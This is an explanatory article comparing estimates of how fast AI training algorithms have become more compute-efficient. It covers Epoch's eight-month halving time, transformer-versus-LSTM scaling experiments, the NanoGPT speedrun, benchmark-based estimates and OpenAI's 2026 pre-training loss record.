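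For language, Ho and colleagues supplemented their main fit with a simpler method, taking models that scored close to a well-known one and measuring how fast training compute fell over time. Compute halved every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM (an Nvidia model), every 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) and every 6.9 months at the level of Gopher (a DeepMind model). These differences are probably mostly noise. The Megatron-LM and GPT-2 groups cover overlapping ranges of loss, so their targets are almost the same, yet one halving time is 2.5 times the other.

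### Three measurements of the transformer's gain

The transformer is the largest single improvement in the period Epoch studied, so it is a good test of whether different methods agree. The 61-fold gain in translation comes from comparing the 2017 transformer with a 2014 system and therefore includes three years of other improvements. Comparing the transformer with GNMT, a Google system only a year older, gives a 9-fold gain.

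Ho and colleagues estimated the gain statistically by adding a term to their equation that lets transformers have a lower loss than other designs of the same date, size and training data. With 103 transformers and 127 other models, they found a gain of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This is close to the GNMT result, and both leave out earlier progress. But their estimate may understate the transformer's full contribution, because the equation also has a yearly trend. Transformers are newer on average than the other models, so the trend can absorb some of their contribution.

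Gundlach and colleagues instead ran controlled experiments, training transformers and LSTMs on the same web text. The LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, processes one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer can directly access all the earlier tokens in its window.

First, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. No single component was worth a factor of two:

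- Normalising the network's internal values before each block instead of after it saved a factor of 1.87.
- AdamW, the modern rule for updating parameters, saved 1.67 over the older method of stochastic gradient descent.
- A newer way of marking each token's position saved 1.44.
- A newer activation function saved 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a predicted improvement of a factor of 21.7, but the measured difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer was only a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old part does worse in a modern design than in its original one, and that testing parts separately therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

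They then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted a scaling law:

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a version with several components from around 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, but the LSTM improves more slowly. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the modern transformer equal gives the compute saved:

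$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 1.9 times as large. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77 for the compute levels of 2017.

Their extrapolation to 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a gain of 352 for the 2017 transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated 6.6 at a similar scale, with an interval that extends up to 28. The fit's yearly trend could explain part of this disagreement, but extrapolation is also a problem. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the curve by almost five orders of magnitude.

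### What scale-dependence does to a halving time

A second improvement also grows with compute. Until 2022, the standard advice, from Kaplan and colleagues, led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting this with the Chinchilla scaling law increased efficiency 3.7 times at 2023 compute levels. Ho and colleagues get similar results, from 1.75 times for a model the size of GPT-2 to 4 times for PaLM, a much larger Google model. Both calculations assume that developers had followed the earlier advice, which is uncertain for many models.

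In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues combine these two gains with 2.6 times for everything else they count, for a total of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it. At smaller scales the total is far lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up from 2026, interpolates the total for 10¹⁸ FLOP. Converting each total into a halving time over 11 years gives:

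| Training compute (FLOP) | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | about 20× | 31 |
| 10¹⁸ | 155× | 18 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,360× | 11 |

The same inventions over the same years imply progress slower than Moore's law for someone with a small budget and more than twice as fast as Moore's law for a leading laboratory. If these curves are right, a halving time is incomplete without the scale of compute it applies to.

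The bottom row is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860, and halving times from 15 months to just under 9. The experiments also used short passages of 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage, and better tuning might have helped the LSTM. The total excludes gains from better training text, which Epoch's figure includes. So the experiments don't refute an eight-month halving time at the frontier, but they make it doubtful that this rate applied to small models.

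They also suggest that the measured trend over time partly reflects growth in compute. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Even if nobody had invented anything after the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing as developers trained larger models, and this could appear as steady yearly progress in a fitted trend. The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger models with the same design gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, which means the compute needed halves every 17 months, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

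This may explain part of the difference between 16 months and eight. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at about that scale the language experiments imply a halving every 18 months, close to the ImageNet result. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the size of training runs matters more here than whether the data are images or text.

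### Tests that hold other things fixed

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and updated its training methods. Ho and colleagues report that this cut its error rate by 60% without making the network larger. Karpathy kept the model, data and compute roughly fixed and measured the change in accuracy. To get a halving time, he would have needed to measure how much less compute the modern methods take to match the 1989 error rate. He also tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network, but Erdil and Besiroglu note that it performed poorly. Like the chess engines that suit newer computers, this modern design works well only with enough compute.

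Dorner's 2021 study of reinforcement learning measured how many samples, rather than how much compute, a program needed to reach a fixed score. Samples are the steps of practice a program takes in a game or simulated environment. Ho and colleagues report that the number needed halved every 5 to 18 months across Atari games and simulated robot control. But a program can learn from fewer samples by doing more calculation on each one, for instance by building a model of its environment and practising inside it, so its compute could stay the same or even rise. The closest equivalent in Epoch's study is the halving time for data, 9.2 months, which is poorly determined.

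### A current record with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. The hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), the source of the training text and the target loss of 3.28 are fixed, but contestants may change almost everything else about the training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. In its July analysis, METR (2026) counted 82 records up to April and a 33-fold gain. At this pace, training time halves every four to five months, much faster than Epoch's eight-month rate.

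However, much of the early gain came from catching up with existing methods. METR found that most of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, applied or adapted techniques that already existed elsewhere. After that, contestants invented more of their own techniques, and training time fell by 57% in about 15 months, which implies a halving time of about a year. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement continued to take around 16 hours of human work during this later period, so there is no clear sign of a slowdown. This estimate relies on rough guesses about how long people worked.

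The contest measures time instead of FLOP, but this makes little difference here. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes nearly all of the speedup to doing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 to running them faster. With the training data held fixed, it finds that efficiency has grown 1.61 times a year since the original GPT-2 in 2019, and METR cites 1.6 to 1.7 from two separate analyses. At these rates, the compute needed halves every 16 to 18 months, about the same as for AlexNet and as the 18 months from the scaling experiments at a similar level of compute. Some of the contest's tricks probably work only on small models, as METR cautions, but Muon, a method for updating parameters that came from the contest, is now used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

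Progress can look much faster when measured in dollars, because the measure includes cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years. That is a fall of 2.5 times a year, or a halving every nine months. If computing became about ten times cheaper per operation, which is the follow-up's estimate for 2019 to 2024, the remaining gain is 60-fold and the halving time is 14 months.

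Better data may explain much of the remaining gap between these results and Epoch's eight months. The follow-up roughly estimates that improved text, and better use of it, added another factor of ten in efficiency since GPT-2. Including that raises the yearly gain to about 2.2 times, which means the compute needed halves every 10 to 11 months. The factor of ten comes from a single test of common-sense reasoning and guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, so it could easily be much too high or too low.

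## Statistical fits and the nine-month ImageNet estimate

The eight-month figure for language models and an earlier estimate for image models both came from fitting an equation with a yearly term to many published results. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet had halved every nine months. Both researchers later worked on the language study, which follows their method, so the two estimates may not be independent.

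### How the ImageNet fit works

Erdil and Besiroglu built on a dataset of 124 published image classifiers and kept at most three networks per paper. They left out re-implementations of older networks, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and networks that came from an automated design search. For each remaining network they took the year Y, the training compute F, the number of training images M and the top-1 accuracy P, and fitted

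$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{year}(Y-2012) + \alpha_{compute}\ln F$$

$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{year}(Y-2012) + \beta_{data}\ln M$$

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the product of two such fractions, one for compute and one for data, so a network with enormous compute but too few images still does poorly. F and M are measured as multiples of AlexNet's values, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. With the fitted constants of 0.889 and 1.783, the equation predicts an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, for AlexNet, close to its actual accuracy of about 63%. Eight years of progress at the fitted rates, with no extra compute or images, would raise the prediction to 78%.

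The halving time is how long the yearly term takes to add as much to C as a doubling of compute would. The estimates are 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, so

$$T = \ln 2 \times \frac{0.154}{0.159} \approx 0.67 \text{ years, or } 8.1 \text{ months.}$$

The published figure is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4. It is higher than the central value of about 8 months because it is the mean over bootstrap refits, and the halving time is calculated by dividing by the yearly coefficient. That coefficient's interval is 0.028 to 0.212. If the compute coefficient stays at 0.154, the top of the range gives a halving time of 6 months, only two below the central value, but the bottom gives 46. A few refits with slow progress can therefore raise the mean considerably.

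The equation assumes a constant yearly rate because there were too few networks to estimate a separate rate for each year. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding that progress was steady.

### Nine months against sixteen

They give two reasons why OpenAI's retraining test produced a halving time of 16 months. One is AlexNet's low accuracy target, but their own halving times for different targets show that it can't explain most of the gap between 16 and nine months. This argument may have looked stronger than it is because the paper's discussion gives AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, which appears to be its error rate. An appendix has the correct figure of around 63%.

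The other reason is better software for graphics processors, such as Nvidia's cuDNN library. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that OpenAI's rebuilt AlexNet already benefited from this software, so the test missed part of the progress. However, OpenAI counted the operations needed for training, and a faster library doesn't change that number. It only lets a chip perform more operations per second.

The same is true of the ImageNet fit wherever the researchers calculated compute from a network's design, its training images and its number of passes through them, which the paper describes as the general approach. Software could matter only under their second method, which multiplies training time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate, often 30%. If the assumed rate were 30% but real utilisation rose from 15% for an old network to 45% for a new one, the method would overstate the old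 network's compute by a factor of 2 and understate the new one's by a factor of 1.5. The new network would then look three times as efficient even if it needed the same number of operations. This could affect some entries but is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A more plausible cause is the scale at which each study examined the networks. OpenAI trained each one only until it matched AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately used networks as their inventors had published them, because some designs help only with a lot of compute. If efficiency gains grow with scale, they should find faster progress. The samples also differ in an important network. EfficientNet, the last in OpenAI's trend, came from an automated search and falls under Erdil and Besiroglu's exclusion rule.

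The difference between the nine-month and sixteen-month estimates may also need no explanation. Sixteen months is well inside the nine-month estimate's interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, and OpenAI's sixteen-month figure changes by several months depending on the learning-rate schedule.

### The same rate from different sources

The ImageNet and language fits agree on the overall rate but not on where the gains came from:

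| | ImageNet | Language, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported halving time for compute | 8.95 months | 8.4 months |
| 95% interval | 3.55 to 25.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Time for progress to match a doubling of data | about 28 months | about 9 months |
| Time for progress to match a doubling of the other input | 8 months (compute) | 12 years (model size) |

For images, nearly all the progress is compute-augmenting, meaning it acts like having more compute. The data-augmenting part is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For language, most of the gain is data-augmenting, according to the point estimates.

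Part of this contrast comes from how the equations are set up. The ImageNet equation has terms for compute and data, and the language equation has terms for model size and data. If a new method learns as much from fewer passes through the same photographs, it saves compute but uses the same number of images, so the ImageNet fit counts it as compute-augmenting. The language equation has no compute term, so it has to assign a similar gain to model size or data. The language split is also unstable across Epoch's own refits. These two fits therefore don't establish that vision researchers learned to save compute while language researchers learned to save text.

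### Algorithms' share of progress

Both studies also estimate how much of the improvement between two particular models came from algorithms. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. Each cause's contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made, so the method averages over all possible orders. Suppose an old model scores 60, a better algorithm alone would raise the score to 70, more compute alone would raise it to 68, and both together would raise it to 80. The algorithm adds 10 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 11 of the 20 points, or 55%. With three causes, there are six orders to average over.

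| Older and newer model | Algorithms | More compute or model size | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 5% | 49% | 46% |

Across all pairs of models, algorithms account for 25 to 70% of the gains in vision and, as Ho and colleagues report, 5 to 40% in language. These shares also depend on how much developers scaled up, so the lower range for language doesn't mean that its algorithms improved more slowly. The fitted equation assumes the same amount of algorithmic progress every year, so it credits a pair of models released a year apart, such as the 2018 transformer and GPT-2, with only one year's worth, however much better the newer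 model's algorithms are. By the estimate that Ho and colleagues use, training compute for language models doubled about every six months. That was faster than the algorithms improved, so one would expect algorithms to account for a low share of the gains even though they improved quickly.

### Whether the agreement is independent confirmation

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns that similar estimates can describe different things. He gives three examples: Epoch's eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei that converts to six months, and a study of the falling cost of running models that converts to seven and a half. He thinks the last figure mostly reflects distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and that Amodei's guess probably counts some hardware gains twice.

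Byrnes calls Epoch's figure mostly an artifact of its method. He relies on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. He argues that if this advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because developers trained bigger transformers, Epoch's method would count the growth as algorithmic progress of about 39% a year.

One commenter doubted that the fit would go wrong in this way, because the data after 2018 include transformers of many sizes and dates. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fitted yearly term should be zero. This argument is right in principle, but as the commenter acknowledged, newer models were usually also bigger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate.

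Two checks by Ho and colleagues bear on the dispute but don't settle it. When they excluded all transformers, the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval, from −30.6 to 34.8 months, is too wide for this to answer Byrnes. When they let the rate change at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterwards. When they put the change at other dates between 2016 and 2020, the difference was small, though the later period was always somewhat faster. Either the transformer's growing advantage or a real acceleration could produce that pattern.

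Byrnes himself estimates that architectures, optimisers and similar changes since the transformer have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 from 2018 to early 2026, or around 30% a year. He stresses that he wrote quickly and is no expert, and some of his factors are guesses. A later experiment supports him on this point. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better recipes cut the compute needed for a fixed score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 3.7, and better text cut it by a factor of 12. Over six years, that is a halving time of about 38 months for recipes alone and 13 months for recipes and text together.

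Those numbers suggest that, at least for small models, the eight-month figure reflects better training text as well as new ideas about networks. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks training data have only a slight effect on perplexity. The experiment with added Wikipedia text that Ho and colleagues cite suggests otherwise. But Patel and Han caution that selecting text carefully may help large models less, because those models have room to learn from almost everything.

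According to the replies to Byrnes, Gopher, a model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of their compute. Byrnes suspects Gopher had better training data, including far more books, though unpublished techniques could also explain the result. Fitted to these models alone, an equation based only on dates would show efficiency falling tenfold in two years. Such cases may average out across hundreds of models, but not if the mix of laboratories in the data changes over time, which is the problem behind Whitfill's objection to Epoch's estimate.

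In its 2026 review, Epoch AI accepts much of this and concludes that scale-dependent gains and better data made almost all existing estimates misleading about the cause of progress. It still defends a rate of several times a year because different approaches all support it, and the review's author, who was also lead author on the language study, doubts that this is a coincidence. He also directly compares GPT-3 with the open model gpt-oss-20b, which does much better on a broad knowledge test after about the same amount of training compute. This works out to a gain of two to five times a year.

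That comparison adds some support, but the agreement between the two fits adds less. The fits use different data, so an error in the language scores can't explain the ImageNet result. However, both equations assume that a year of progress saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and compute grew quickly in both fields. Gains that depend on scale would therefore raise the yearly term in both fits.

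### Benchmarks instead of text prediction

Newer studies measure what models can do instead of how well they predict text, and most report much faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

$$C = k\,\ln F + b$$

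Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that share one training recipe, and only three generations of Meta's Llama models qualified, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

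$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The weak point of the estimate is k. The first two Llama generations give gains of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 has a lower k and gives 20 times a year. The researchers don't know why and are more suspicious of that result. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Choosing the models with the best algorithms for their date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9 times a year.

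The researcher Aaron Scher used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, he tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach it. His preferred weighted average showed this compute falling by a factor of about 60 a year, but the median across levels was a factor of 16 a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
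| Epoch's language fit, 2012–2023 | 3× | 7.6 |
| Capability scale, most capable models | 6× | 4.6 |
| Capability scale, best algorithms for their date | 9× | 3.8 |
| Scher, median | 16× | 3.0 |
| Scher, weighted average | about 60× | 2.0 |

Scher's median is a safer estimate than the average, which is pulled up by one outlier. At one capability level the apparent gain was 30,000 times a year, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier. That trend began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and about a week later a model with a much smaller estimated budget reached the same level. The gap reflects which laboratory had released a model, rather than an order-of-magnitude efficiency gain made in a week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another expensive model, the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16.

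Even the median measures something broader than the eight-month figure. Scher calls it catch-up progress, meaning how quickly someone can reproduce a capability that already exists, and it includes the help new models get from the output of older ones. Many of the later models also reason at length before answering, which reduces the training compute they need but requires more computation at each use. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests. Scher's overall guess is a gain of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

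Switching to benchmarks does not by itself produce such high rates. Patel and Han also used benchmarks and found a combined gain of only about 1.9 times a year, but they controlled the recipes and scale and left out post-training. Another 2025 estimate in the review, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, also includes some post-training but is only 3 times a year. Post-training, larger scale and catch-up are therefore the likelier reasons for the higher figures. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

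### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that use the older measure again. Pachocki (2026) published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

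This does not mean that algorithms began to improve seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a laboratory uses more compute or better data. Converting the new slope into a halving time would require knowing how much loss falls with each doubling of compute, which corresponds to k on the capability scale. The result would still be growth in effective compute, so one would have to subtract the growth in physical compute to find the algorithmic part.

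Much of the jump may plausibly not be new algorithmic progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, research advanced more steadily than the flat years and steep months suggest. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the record may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens, and that the test sample is small.

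The record does help explain the benchmark estimates. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. Scher found that compute requirements fell 16-fold or more per year over largely the same period. Loss does not measure gains from post-training and reasoning because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.
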